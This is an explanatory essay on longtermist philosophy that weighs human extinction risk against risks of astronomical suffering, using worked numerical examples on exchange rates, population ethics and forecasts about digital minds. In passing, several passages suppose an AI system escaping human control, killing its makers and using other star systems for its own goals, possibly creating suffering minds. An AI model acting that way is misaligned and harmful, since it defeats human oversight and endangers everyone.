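# Extinction risk and suffering risk: where reducing one raises or lowers the other

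## The two risks and how they came to be compared

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out and leaves no descendants. Suffering risk, usually shortened to s-risk, is the chance of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. People who care about the long-term future disagree over which to work on first. The choice matters in practice because work on one risk can affect the other. Humanity has to survive to build any civilisation across many planets, whether good or terrible, so preventing extinction keeps both the best and the worst futures possible. But a war between great powers or an AI system that escapes human control could lead to either disaster, so reducing those dangers may lower both risks.

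Most participants in the debate are longtermists, who hold that people today can predictably influence the very distant future and that doing so should be a leading moral priority. Many also belong to the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good.

### Extinction, existential risk and s-risk

Humanity has not gone extinct in this sense if people slowly turn into another biological species, or into minds that run on computers and carry on human culture, because these count as its descendants. A nuclear war that kills 99% of people is not extinction either, if the survivors' line continues. An AI that kills its makers does not count as a descendant. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, also distinguishes the process of dying out from the condition of being extinct. The process may involve billions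 of painful deaths, while the condition involves no human suffering, so a person can consistently think the process terrible and the condition neutral.

Existential risk includes more than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent world dictatorship might therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), complained that writers often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction. They also disliked the definition because it puts outcomes with vast suffering in the same category as outcomes with nobody left to suffer.

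Authors define s-risks differently. The definition above, whose wording Knutsson adopts from the s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann, compares the suffering with all past suffering on Earth. Althaus and Gloor instead ask whether the suffering is significant relative to all the future suffering that people can expect to influence. If that future suffering turned out to be enormous, an event that produced a thousand times all past suffering could be a small fraction of it, and would then be an s-risk for Baumann but not for Althaus and Gloor. Baumann's definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require a forecast of how much suffering people can influence.

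The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of a large project, such as spreading wildlife to new planets without regard for how the animals fare. Agential s-risks come from beings who inflict harm on purpose. Natural s-risks come from processes that happen without anyone's intervention, like those that make wild animals on Earth suffer now.

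Extinction and s-risk can occur separately, together, or not at all. If an engineered virus killed every human being and no other intelligent life ever left Earth, that would be extinction without an s-risk, because the suffering would be terrible for everyone alive but not astronomical in scale. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, describes a civilisation that spreads through space and contains almost no happiness, where 90% of a vast population suffer moderately and 10% suffer strongly or unbearably. If humanity's descendants lived in that civilisation, the s-risk would have occurred without extinction.

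Both disasters could also happen, one after the other. An AI indifferent to human welfare might kill everyone and then use the matter and energy of other star systems for its own goals. Althaus and Gloor mention that such a system might build worker robots and simulations of ancestral Earths, and some of these could contain minds that suffer.

A mostly happy future can still contain an s-risk. Gloor imagines an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Althaus and Gloor had earlier given a more lopsided example, with 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy make up only one in ten billion, which would be less than one person in today's population, but there are more than a million billion times as many of them as there are people alive now. Althaus and Gloor class this future as an s-risk but not as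 an existential risk, because humanity has achieved nearly all of its potential.

Mixed futures also show the limits of a popular way to introduce s-risks. Bostrom once classified risks by scope (how many people and generations they affect) and severity, with existential risks being transgenerational in scope and terminal in severity. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* introduces s-risks by keeping that scope and raising the severity from terminal to "hellish". This works well for a future in which everyone is miserable. But in Gloor's 99% future, "hellish" describes the victims' lives, and people disagree about whether the outcome as a whole is worse than extinction.

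### Why both groups look to the far future

The case for looking so far ahead rests mostly on arithmetic. In 1984 Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse than the step from peace to 99%. Pettigrew (2022) quantifies the difference in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a stable population of 10 billion, peace brings 10¹⁹ years of human life. After the 99% war, the population falls to about 80 million but recovers within a thousand years, and just under 8 × 10¹² life-years are lost. The war that kills everyone removes more than 9 × 10¹⁸ further life-years, over a million times as many.

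Totals this large can outweigh very small probabilities. Pettigrew compares two donations of the same sum. One buys malaria nets and has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so it adds an expected 630 life-years. The other lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion and adds an expected 9,000 or so life-years. Pettigrew presents this calculation to criticise the argument built on it, and he immediately points out that counting life-years ignores how good or bad those lives are.

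People who worry about s-risks use the same kind of arithmetic with suffering in place of life-years. Gloor supposes that 10% of possible futures continue exactly as the world is today, with all suffering confined to Earth, and that another 10% are the miserable space-faring civilisation described above. One project would turn every future of the present-day kind into a paradise. Another would shift one percentage point of probability from the miserable futures to futures like the present. If a present-day future contains 1 unit of suffering and a miserable one contains *N* units, the paradise project prevents 0.1 units in expectation and the other prevents 0.01 × (*N* − 1). The second figure is larger when *N* exceeds 11, and on any astronomical scale *N* would be in the billions or far higher.

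Space settlement makes the scale astronomical. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) place nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity in scenarios where humans or their successors colonise space, because those scenarios contain nearly all the expected beings. One reason is the number of planets, and another is the energy available. Tomasik (2011) notes in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and that a civilisation that harnessed more of it could run many orders of magnitude more computation, some of which might amount to minds.

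The exact odds of settlement matter little, as a rough calculation shows. Pettigrew's billion peaceful years on Earth come to about 10¹⁷ lives if each lasts a century. Suppose that a settled future would contain 10³⁵ beings, a number Althaus and Gloor chose as an illustration, not a forecast, and that settlement has only a one-in-a-million chance. The settled future still contributes 10²⁹ expected lives, a trillion times as many as the future on Earth. Avoiding this result requires rejecting settlement as practically impossible or denying that most of these beings would be conscious. The second doubt is serious because the largest population figures depend on digital minds, and the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes in its guide that their capacity to suffer is philosophically controversial.

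Large stakes give people a reason to act only if present actions can change the odds. Whether they can is contested, and this is as much a problem for people who try to prevent astronomical suffering as for people who try to secure astronomical happiness.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Gloor classifies views by what they recommend in practice, given the facts. Downside-focused views mainly recommend making bad futures less likely, while upside-focused views mainly recommend making very good futures more likely. The narrower term "suffering-focused ethics" covers moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. People who hold these moral views are usually downside-focused, but people can also be downside-focused for other reasons, such as caring most about preventing rights violations or giving extra weight to the interests of whoever is worst off.

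Gloor explains the difference by where each side sees the largest gap in value. Upside-focused people see it between a paradise spanning many galaxies and everything else, so even a perfect society confined to Earth seems modest by comparison, while downside-focused people see it between astronomical suffering and everything else. Upside-focused people therefore rank the future in which 1% of lives are constant misery close to the best outcome. Mildly downside-focused people rank it roughly level with the world continuing as it is today, and strongly downside-focused people rank it well below that. Both sides accept that some futures are worse than extinction, but they disagree about how much suffering a future may contain, or risk, and still be worth bringing about.

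Whether a person's view is downside-focused or upside-focused in practice depends on how much the odds of each outcome can be shifted, as well as on the person's values. Suppose one project lowers the chance of an astronomically miserable future, and another, at the same cost, raises the chance of an equally large happy one. Anna counts happiness and suffering equally. If the first project shifts the odds by three in a million and the second by one in a million, she should choose the first, so her view is downside-focused. Ben thinks it takes ten units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering. If the first project shifts the odds by one in a million and the second by twenty in a million, he should choose the second, because twenty is more than one times ten. His view is then upside-focused, although he cares far more about suffering than Anna does.

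These facts are hard to establish. If a very good future requires many things to go right together, while a bad one can come about in many ways, even people who value happiness highly have reason to concentrate on preventing bad futures. Some views depend less on these facts. Gloor is confident that anyone who sees little value in adding happy beings to the world will be largely downside-focused. A few people give overriding weight to the continued existence of conscious life, almost regardless of how well it goes, and they will be upside-focused whatever the forecasts are.

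Prioritizing s-risks does not require believing that the average future is bad. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly by a wide margin, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They add that the median future is less likely to be good than this average suggests, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain huge amounts of it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and someone who is optimistic overall may still prioritize them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) called s-risks comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. The two statements are compatible because the paper was describing s-risks in general, which include mixed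 futures.

### The debate since 2011

The debate has been small, and much of it has taken place in essays on the websites of the organisations involved and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where there is no formal peer review. It goes back to Tomasik's essay of December 2011. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term "s-risk".

In September 2016 the Foundational Research Institute, which later renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk, published Althaus and Gloor's case for treating s-risks as a neglected priority separate from existential risk. The following year Sotala and Gloor, then both at the institute, compared the two risks in the journal *Informatica* and discussed superintelligent AI as a possible source of both and remedy for both. In 2018 Gloor examined the main longtermist causes, including extinction risk, from a downside-focused point of view.

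In the same year, Brauner and Grosse-Holz, with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism, concluded that efforts to reduce extinction risk seem positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, discussed the goals that both groups share. Anthony DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021 with *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"*. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues later wrote another reply, which recommends reading the two papers together.

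In a January 2022 paper, Pettigrew used decision theory to examine how the case for preventing extinction changes if morality requires people to be averse to risk. By August he had retitled the paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Knutsson's March 2025 article approaches both risks through the ethics of risk, which studies when one person may expose another to danger without consent.

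## How preventing extinction can raise expected suffering

The amount of suffering to expect from the future depends on whether humanity survives and on what happens in either case. Let *q* be the chance that humanity or its descendants survive, *S*₁ the suffering expected in a surviving future, and *S*₂ the suffering expected after human extinction. Then

expected suffering = *q* × *S*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *S*₂

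*S*₁ is an average over all futures in which humanity survives, good and bad, weighted by probability. *S*₂ may be above zero, since wild animals could outlive humanity and other civilisations may exist.

A project can change *q*, *S*₁ or *S*₂, or several at once. If it raises *q* and leaves the others unchanged, expected suffering changes by the increase in *q* multiplied by (*S*₁ − *S*₂). The project therefore raises expected suffering if a future in which humanity survives contains more suffering than a future without people. Gloor thinks it probably does, because extinction would make space settlement much less likely.

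### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of survival is 0.80, that a surviving future contains 10 units of suffering, and that a future after extinction contains 2. Expected suffering is 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4 units. If a programme against engineered pandemics raises the chance of survival to 0.81 and has no other effect, expected suffering rises to 8.48, because the programme moves one percentage point of probability from the future with 2 units to the future with 10.

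Suppose the programme also makes surviving futures slightly better, perhaps because governments that worked together on pandemics go on to avoid a later war. If *S*₁ falls by 1%, from 10 to 9.9, the total is 0.81 × 9.9 + 0.19 × 2 = 8.399, slightly below the starting point. This small improvement can cancel the rise in expected suffering because it applies to every future in which humanity survives, while the gain in survival affects only one future in a hundred. With these numbers, a project that raised the chance of survival by one in a million would need to reduce *S*₁ by only about a millionth to keep the total unchanged.

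Side effects can also make the result worse. Althaus and Gloor suggest that disaster shelters may help humanity survive but also lead to worse futures, if the societies that rebuild have harsher values and fiercer arms races. The futures a project saves may differ from the average surviving future. If a shelter saves futures with 18 units of suffering each, expected suffering rises by 0.16 units for each percentage point it adds to the chance of survival, twice the increase from the pandemic programme. If it saves futures with 2 units each, expected suffering doesn't change.

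Althaus and Gloor expect measures that make the world more stable to improve both the chance of survival and the quality of what follows, and they hope some AI safety work will do the same. Such measures reduce the conflict between the two goals but do not remove it. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus (2018) considers it implausible that a single project would be the most cost-effective way to achieve both. People with limited money and time still have to decide which goal to favour.

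### Adding happiness

Few people judge the future by its suffering alone. Suppose that a surviving future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, again invented numbers, and that extinction leaves neither. For someone who needs *x* units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, survival is worth 100 − 5*x*, which is positive if *x* is below 20. Survival is worth 50 units if *x* is 10, but −150 if *x* is 50, and someone with the higher rate would prefer an empty world.

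Althaus and Gloor's general rule is that preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that person's exchange rate. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. A few tickets win a utopia that almost everyone would welcome, many win great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some win unprecedented suffering. Preventing extinction is therefore less attractive to people with higher exchange rates.

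Their rule needs an adjustment if suffering continues after extinction. If the world without people contains 2 units of suffering, survival adds only 3 and is worth having whenever the rate is below about 33. If extinction would lead to more suffering than survival, preventing extinction reduces suffering, and even a person who gives happiness no weight should welcome survival.

A person can also think survival is valuable and still have better things to do than promote it. In the original case, a surviving future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and the chance of survival is 0.80. Suppose two projects cost the same. One raises the chance of survival by a percentage point, while the other only cuts the suffering in surviving futures by a tenth, from 5 units to 4.5. For someone with an exchange rate of 5, a surviving future is worth 75 units, so the first project is worth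 0.75 units. The second is worth 0.80 × 0.5 × 5, or 2 units. In this example, the second project is better at any exchange rate above about 2.2, although survival is worth having at any rate up to 20. Much of the disagreement over priorities could therefore persist among people who all want humanity to survive.

According to Althaus, the choice depends on how a person's exchange rate compares with the ratio of good to bad they expect in the future. The further the expected ratio exceeds the exchange rate, the stronger the case for reducing extinction risk. An expected ratio below the exchange rate favours work on s-risks or on the general quality of the future. He adds that even someone very optimistic with a low exchange rate may find something better to fund than extinction prevention, such as making the very best futures more likely.

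Whether someone favors preventing extinction can depend more on their forecast of the future than on their moral views. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists privately put the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. On that forecast, someone who weighs suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness would still want humanity to survive. Althaus and Gloor consider the ratio far too high, because such an extreme prediction would require an enormous amount of evidence.

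### Gloor's four scenarios

Gloor uses four equally long scenarios to show how an exchange rate changes priorities. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues as it is today, with extreme poverty, mental illness and factory farms, and most wild animals dying before they can reproduce. "Astronomical suffering" is the miserable space-faring civilisation described earlier. In "small paradise", people stay on Earth, abolish suffering, and feel happiness beyond anything possible with present technology. "Astronomical paradise" extends that life across as many galaxies as possible.

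Gloor assigns no quantities to the scenarios. The invented ones below show how the distances between them change with the exchange rate.

| Scenario | Happiness | Suffering | Value at 1 to 1 | Value at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Astronomical suffering | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000,000 |
| Business as usual | 1 | 1 | 0 | −999 |
| Small paradise | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Astronomical paradise | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

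The scenarios rank in the same order at both exchange rates. At 1 to 1, the step from small to astronomical paradise is worth about a hundred times as much as the step from astronomical suffering to business as usual, so the view is upside-focused. At 1,000 to 1, the step out of astronomical suffering is worth about ten times as much as the step to astronomical paradise, so the view is downside-focused.

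Weakly downside-focused views still rate the large paradise as much better than the small one, because they treat additional happy lives as important. A strongly downside-focused person may even prefer the small paradise, since something could go wrong on the way to the large one. But Gloor doubts that a small paradise could last, because keeping a society stable for millions of years may require technology advanced enough to let it expand as well.

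He estimates that a view becomes downside-focused in practice if it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating optimised happiness. At lower rates, he thinks, the priorities depend on other details of the view. In the table, the two large gaps are equal at a rate of about 100, but only because the invented paradise holds a hundred times as much happiness as the miserable civilisation holds suffering. This break-even rate also depends on how much people can change the odds, and falls to about 10 if they can shift only a tenth as much probability towards paradise as away from astronomical suffering.

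### What an exchange rate compares

An exchange rate between happiness and suffering means little until someone specifies which kinds of each are being traded. Althaus doubts that either has objective units, and he points out that a single rate may not describe all of one person's trades. Someone might accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but accept a week of depression for one happy hour.

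To get rates that can be compared between people, Althaus proposes asking them to imagine creating a world with 100 people in extreme suffering and *X* people in a utopia where everyone is kind and intelligent and nobody suffers involuntarily. They then give the smallest *X* for which they would create it. Someone who answers 5,000 requires 50 flourishing lives for each terrible one. If the lives are comparable, this person should also welcome Gloor's mostly happy future in which 1% suffer greatly. Someone who answers one million requires 10,000 to one and should reject that future. Althaus warns that the answers will shift with the wording, for instance if the question is about preserving a world instead of creating one.

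*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) tested such judgments in nine experiments with 5,776 participants, asking among other things whether people weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* cites it as finding that people tend to weigh suffering considerably more heavily. That supports an exchange rate above one, but a rate of 1,000 is far higher, and the view that no amount of happiness is enough is more extreme still.

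### Why some people hold very high exchange rates

The main reason is how severe the worst suffering is. In an introduction to suffering-focused views, Knutsson and Vinding mention the most horrendous tortures in history and a person whose entire family has just been murdered. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, doubts that other people's pleasure can make up for experiences like these. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022), he cites Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a basement. Some citizens learn of the child and leave. Vinding argues that philosophers who think the city's happiness outweighs the child's misery should explain what "outweigh" means and why the claim is true, but rarely do.

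In his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding imagines a civilisation so large that trillions of beings in constant agony would be only a small minority. He thinks a person can regard additional happiness as good and still deny that it outweighs the suffering of those beings. Knutsson goes further and denies that positive welfare exists, so for him the best possible population size is zero.

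A different argument starts from views about creating people. The Foundational Research Institute's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* discusses a principle from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured making existing people happier but was neutral about creating new happy people. If adding a happy person is neutral while adding a miserable one is bad, no number of new happy lives can compensate for new miserable ones. Nearly everyone in the far future would be a new person. Someone who accepts both claims therefore has an infinite exchange rate between suffering and happiness in the far future, even if she accepts ordinary trade-offs between them for people alive today.

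### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 critique of the case for preventing extinction gives a more formal argument. He begins with a problem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius raised for total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total happiness minus total suffering. Parfit had shown that this view can rank an enormous population of lives barely worth living above a smaller population of excellent lives, a result he called the Repugnant Conclusion. In Arrhenius's version, the larger population also includes a great many people who only suffer.

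Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first world contains 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each and no suffering. Its total welfare is 1 trillion. The second world contains 100 billion people in torment, at −100 each, which subtracts 10 trillion, and people whose lives are barely good, at +1 each. If there are more than 11 trillion people with barely good lives, the second world has the higher total, so total utilitarianism ranks it above the first, a result called the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

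Raising the exchange rate doesn't solve the problem. At 1,000 to 1, the torment counts for minus 10,000 trillion, and 10,001 trillion barely good lives make the two worlds equal in value. Any finite rate gives the same result if there are enough barely good lives. To rule this out, DiGiovanni proposes the principle that a world of arbitrarily great happiness and no suffering is never worse than a world in which arbitrarily many beings experience only terrible suffering, whoever else lives there. A natural way to satisfy the principle is to hold that suffering beyond some intensity can never be outweighed. Philosophers call such a view lexical because severe suffering takes priority over everything else, as the first letter of a word does in dictionary order.

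The argument bears on extinction because DiGiovanni expects the average surviving future to resemble a milder form of the second world, with astronomically many miserable lives among a much larger number of neutral or happy ones. On a lexical view, the happy lives cannot outweigh the miserable ones, so whether survival is better than extinction depends only on which leads to the greater amount of extreme suffering. He also describes a less absolute view, on which additional happy lives count for less as their number grows, while additional miserable lives keep their full weight. The number of happy lives needed to outweigh each miserable one is then modest for a population on Earth but enormous for a population spread across galaxies. DiGiovanni recommends work on s-risks and other improvements to the future, and he rejects any deliberate attempt to raise extinction risk.

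### Replies

One reply appeals to scope neglect, people's tendency to respond weakly to differences between large numbers. Readers may feel that the crowd in the second world is worth little simply because nobody can picture 11 trillion lives. *Intuitions about large number cases* reports that several philosophers discount common reactions to a related case, in which a vast number of hangnails add up to something worse than torture, arguing that people cannot adequately imagine such numbers. In his *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, Vinding answers that people also fail to grasp how bad extreme suffering is, particularly while they feel fine, and that this bias may be stronger. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds several arguments for distrusting intuitions about large numbers unconvincing.

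Even if scope neglect weakens the intuition, that would not show that the exchange rate is low. Adding up all the lives instead of relying on intuition would not show it either, because this assumes a single scale on which happiness cancels suffering, and DiGiovanni denies that the most extreme suffering belongs on such a scale.

Lexical views have serious problems of their own. In a long series of pains from torture to a stubbed toe, each only slightly milder than the last, it seems at every step that a thousand people with the milder pain would be worse than one person with the stronger pain. Repeating that judgment down the series implies that enough stubbed toes are worse than torture. A lexical view has to reject the thousand-to-one judgment at some step. It must therefore hold that some pain is so bad that no number of people with a barely milder pain could match it, and any choice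 of where to put that boundary looks arbitrary.

Small probabilities are also a problem for a strict lexical view, which ranks a mediocre world above a near-perfect one that carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of a single episode of extreme suffering. DiGiovanni acknowledges this but replies that ordinary expected-value reasoning has a similar problem, since it can favour a world of agony that offers a minuscule chance of sufficiently immense bliss. Even so, someone with an infinite exchange rate must decide whether humanity should survive by comparing how much extreme suffering there would be either way, however slight the difference, and must ignore everything else that survival would bring.

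Suffering-focused people can avoid the boundary by letting small pains add up, but they then face an objection that Vinding discusses in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*. If only suffering counts and all of it can be added together, a small population in hell is better than a large enough near-paradise in which every life includes one slightly unpleasant moment. Vinding finds this unacceptable and takes it as a reason to prefer lexical views.

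Vinding also argues that the corresponding implication of classical utilitarianism is worse. Suppose that everyone in a huge utopia feels 100 units of pleasure at all times, except for one moment at 99. Creating a hell with a billion units of suffering would be right under classical utilitarianism if it restored the missing unit to more than a billion people, although nobody in the utopia was suffering. In the case against the suffering-focused view, the hell at least spares other people some pain. This comparison is persuasive against a utilitarian who thinks that only suffering-focused views have ugly implications, but it does not make the small hell any more acceptable. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, or something worse, without giving up some other compelling principle. DiGiovanni concludes from such impossibility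 results that people should be very uncertain about population ethics.

The other main reply is that happy lives are valuable in themselves. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, discusses whether bringing more people with good lives into existence would make the world better. Vinding once believed that it would, and he explains why in his essays. Death is bad and leaves the world with less conscious life. Failing to create a happy person has the same effect, so he thought it must be bad too. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering, frustrated wishes and unfinished projects it involves, none of which affect a person who never exists. On this view, the badness of death doesn't imply that failing to create a happy person is bad. But it doesn't imply that happy lives are worthless either, so someone can accept Vinding's account of death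 and still value happy lives for their own sake.

Gloor observes that many people find the worst suffering far stronger than the best happiness, and he offers two explanations. The first is that natural selection may have limited pleasure more than pain, because an animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food and mates, while few animals would choose to give themselves unlimited pain. If so, technology might remove that limit and bring the two extremes closer together. The second is that the difference lies in the nature of happiness and suffering, so even perfected happiness would lack the moral urgency of relieving agony. Since presumably nobody has experienced either extreme, Gloor thinks people should be very unsure how much happiness it would take to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

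## Whether a surviving future would be good

Judging whether survival would be good requires a forecast of how much happiness and suffering the future will contain, as well as an exchange rate between them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make that forecast in two ways. They first imagine today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread across other planets. Then, without extrapolating from today's world, they ask what the powerful beings of a distant future would want and how that would affect everyone else. In both cases they assume that adding a good life makes the world better and adding a bad life makes it worse.

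### Today's world on many planets

The first forecast depends mainly on animals, because there are so many of them. Farmed land animals outnumber people three or four to one, and farmed fish about thirteen to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, using Tomasik's estimates, calculate that for every person there are 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders.

The average human life is probably good, since most people in surveys say they are happy, although people may overstate their happiness or value their lives for reasons other than how they feel. Factory farms hold 93% of farmed animals and probably give them bad lives on average. Wild animals' lives are harder to judge, but the average may well be bad, because many small species produce enormous numbers of young that live briefly and die painfully.

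Whether a surviving future would be good overall depends on how much an insect counts compared with a person. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's mathematical model, settling space has positive expected value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number.

A simplified version with invented round numbers shows why. Suppose that a person has 100 billion neurons, an insect has 100,000, and there are 100,000 insects for each person. Each person contributes 1 unit of welfare, and insect lives are as bad, relative to their moral weight, as human lives are good. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, one person counts as much as a million insects, so the insects subtract 0.1 and the total per person is +0.9. If it is proportional to the square root of neuron count, one person counts as much as 1,000 insects,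 so the same insects subtract 100 and the total is −99.

Other assumptions can also change the sign. With 100 million insects per person, the bottom of today's range, insects would subtract 100 units even when weighted by neuron count. The total is therefore positive only if there are far fewer insects per person than today or if insect lives are only slightly bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of animals to people to fall, because people have been shrinking wild populations and may give up factory farming. But they have little confidence in their figures for insects and conclude that the sign is unclear. It is more clearly negative at high exchange rates. In the simplified version, the total of +0.9 becomes negative at any rate above 10.

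DiGiovanni also expects factory farming to decline, but he doubts that it will be a unique mistake. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering that humans cause would have been badly wrong, and people may find it even harder to empathise with digital minds than with chickens. He also calculates that if humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wild animals, or simulations of them, to the equivalent of a million Earths, survival adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation. For someone who counts only suffering, that would cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering on Earth.

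### What powerful beings would want

The second forecast starts from the expectation that technology will probably give future agents far more power to shape the world than people have now. How good the future is would then depend heavily on what they care about beyond their own lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare these agents' goals with those a person today would hold after ideal reflection, with all the time, knowledge and intelligence she could want. Future agents might share her goals, care about things she would be neutral about, or value exactly what she would think is bad.

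Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it very unlikely that future agents' goals will be the exact opposite of those of a person today, because there are so many possible goals and few of them are the reverse of hers. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips isn't specifically opposed to flourishing life, just as people aren't specifically opposed to paperclips. If future agents reflect on morality, they will do so under better conditions than people have today, which should bring their goals closer to hers. If they don't reflect, or if an AI that nobody controls replaces humanity, their goals are more likely to be unrelated to hers than opposed to them.

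DiGiovanni accepts much of this, but argues that although future people may well understand ethics better than people do now, it doesn't follow that their world will contain more good than bad. Any civilisation that lasts will descend from individuals and cultures that approved of life and reproduction, so it may keep a bias towards spreading life however long it reflects. Someone with a low exchange rate has little to fear from that bias, because she also wants more happy beings, but someone with a very high rate could agree with her descendants about nearly everything else and still find their future terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that the argument is less convincing for people who expect their considered values to remain unusual.

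### Indifference and the powerless

Agents who do not want suffering can still cause it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the examples of slave owners, who wanted wealth, and meat eaters, who want meat. Suffering is a side effect in both cases, so they consider powerful and powerless beings separately.

They expect the powerful to do well, because such beings will use their technology to improve their own lives, and because a civilisation coordinated enough to survive and settle space should also be good at resolving disputes. DiGiovanni is less sure, since game theory offers several reasons why rational parties can fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Even if the powerful do well, their welfare may make little difference to the total, because powerless beings could far outnumber them. These might include animals on new planets and digital minds whose owners use them for work,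 experiments or entertainment.

Nobody knows how a digital worker would feel by default. Natural selection may have made pain stronger than pleasure in animals, but engineers who design minds need not copy that imbalance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that owners could avoid most suffering without losing much productivity, so even a little concern for the workers would prevent much of it. DiGiovanni replies that factory farming shows how badly the powerful may treat the powerless for even a mild convenience.

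The optimistic conclusion depends most on minds created to feel as good or as bad as possible. They would feel far more happiness or suffering for the same resources than minds designed for work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect many more agents to want to create bliss than agony, and in one calculation they guess that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic goals as to the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most.

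Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources. It spends 40 on creating happy minds, 1 on creating miserable minds and 959 on projects that aren't meant to affect anyone's welfare. Each unit spent on creating minds produces 100 units of happiness or suffering, while each unit spent on the other projects causes 1 unit of suffering as a side effect. The totals are 4,000 units of happiness and 1,059 of suffering, so this future is worth having at exchange rates below about 3.8 units of happiness per unit of suffering.

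| What changes | Happiness | Suffering | Future is good at rates below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 4,000 | 1,059 | 3.8 |
| Spending on happy and miserable minds is 40 to 4 | 4,000 | 1,356 | 2.9 |
| Purpose-built minds feel only a tenth as much | 400 | 969 | 0.4 |
| The other projects cause no suffering | 4,000 | 100 | 40 |

Replacing the 40-to-1 ratio with DiGiovanni's makes less difference here than changing the assumptions about how workers fare or how much a purpose-built mind can feel. If such minds feel only a tenth as much, the future is bad even if happiness and suffering count equally. At an exchange rate of 1,000, it is bad in every row. This fits Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion that space settlement has negative expected value only on views that give fairly strong priority to avoiding bad things. But the calculation also shows that their conclusion depends heavily on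 facts about digital minds that nobody has yet been able to observe.

### Selection for expansion

Competition could change what future agents care about. Altruism probably evolved because early humans lived in small groups of relatives, where helping others often helped spread the helper's own genes. Agents who can calculate when cooperation benefits them have less need for altruism, so over many generations selection might leave only the desire for power and influence.

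Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer with an argument from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. He argues that selection among agents who plan far ahead favours patience, and that a patient altruist will gather resources now to do good later. DiGiovanni objects that patience helps anyone with a long-term goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could be extremely patient, and so could a dictator with technology that lets him live indefinitely.

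The researcher Jim Buhler applies the same reasoning to space. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilisations with the most territory will tend to be those that wanted it most. Concern about suffering can slow expansion, for instance if the fastest way to settle new planets involves digital workers who suffer. Civilisations that refuse to use such workers will control less of the universe, which suggests that the most powerful civilisations will care less about suffering than people do today.

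The strength of this effect depends on who is competing. Suppose two groups leave the same planet for a star 1,000 light years away, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 98%. The faster group arrives about ten years earlier, and if the first to arrive owns the star, a slightly faster group wins everything along the route. If two civilisations instead start far apart and never meet, the faster one settles a region only about 3% larger at the same two speeds. Buhler therefore expects selection within a civilisation to matter much more than selection between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early.

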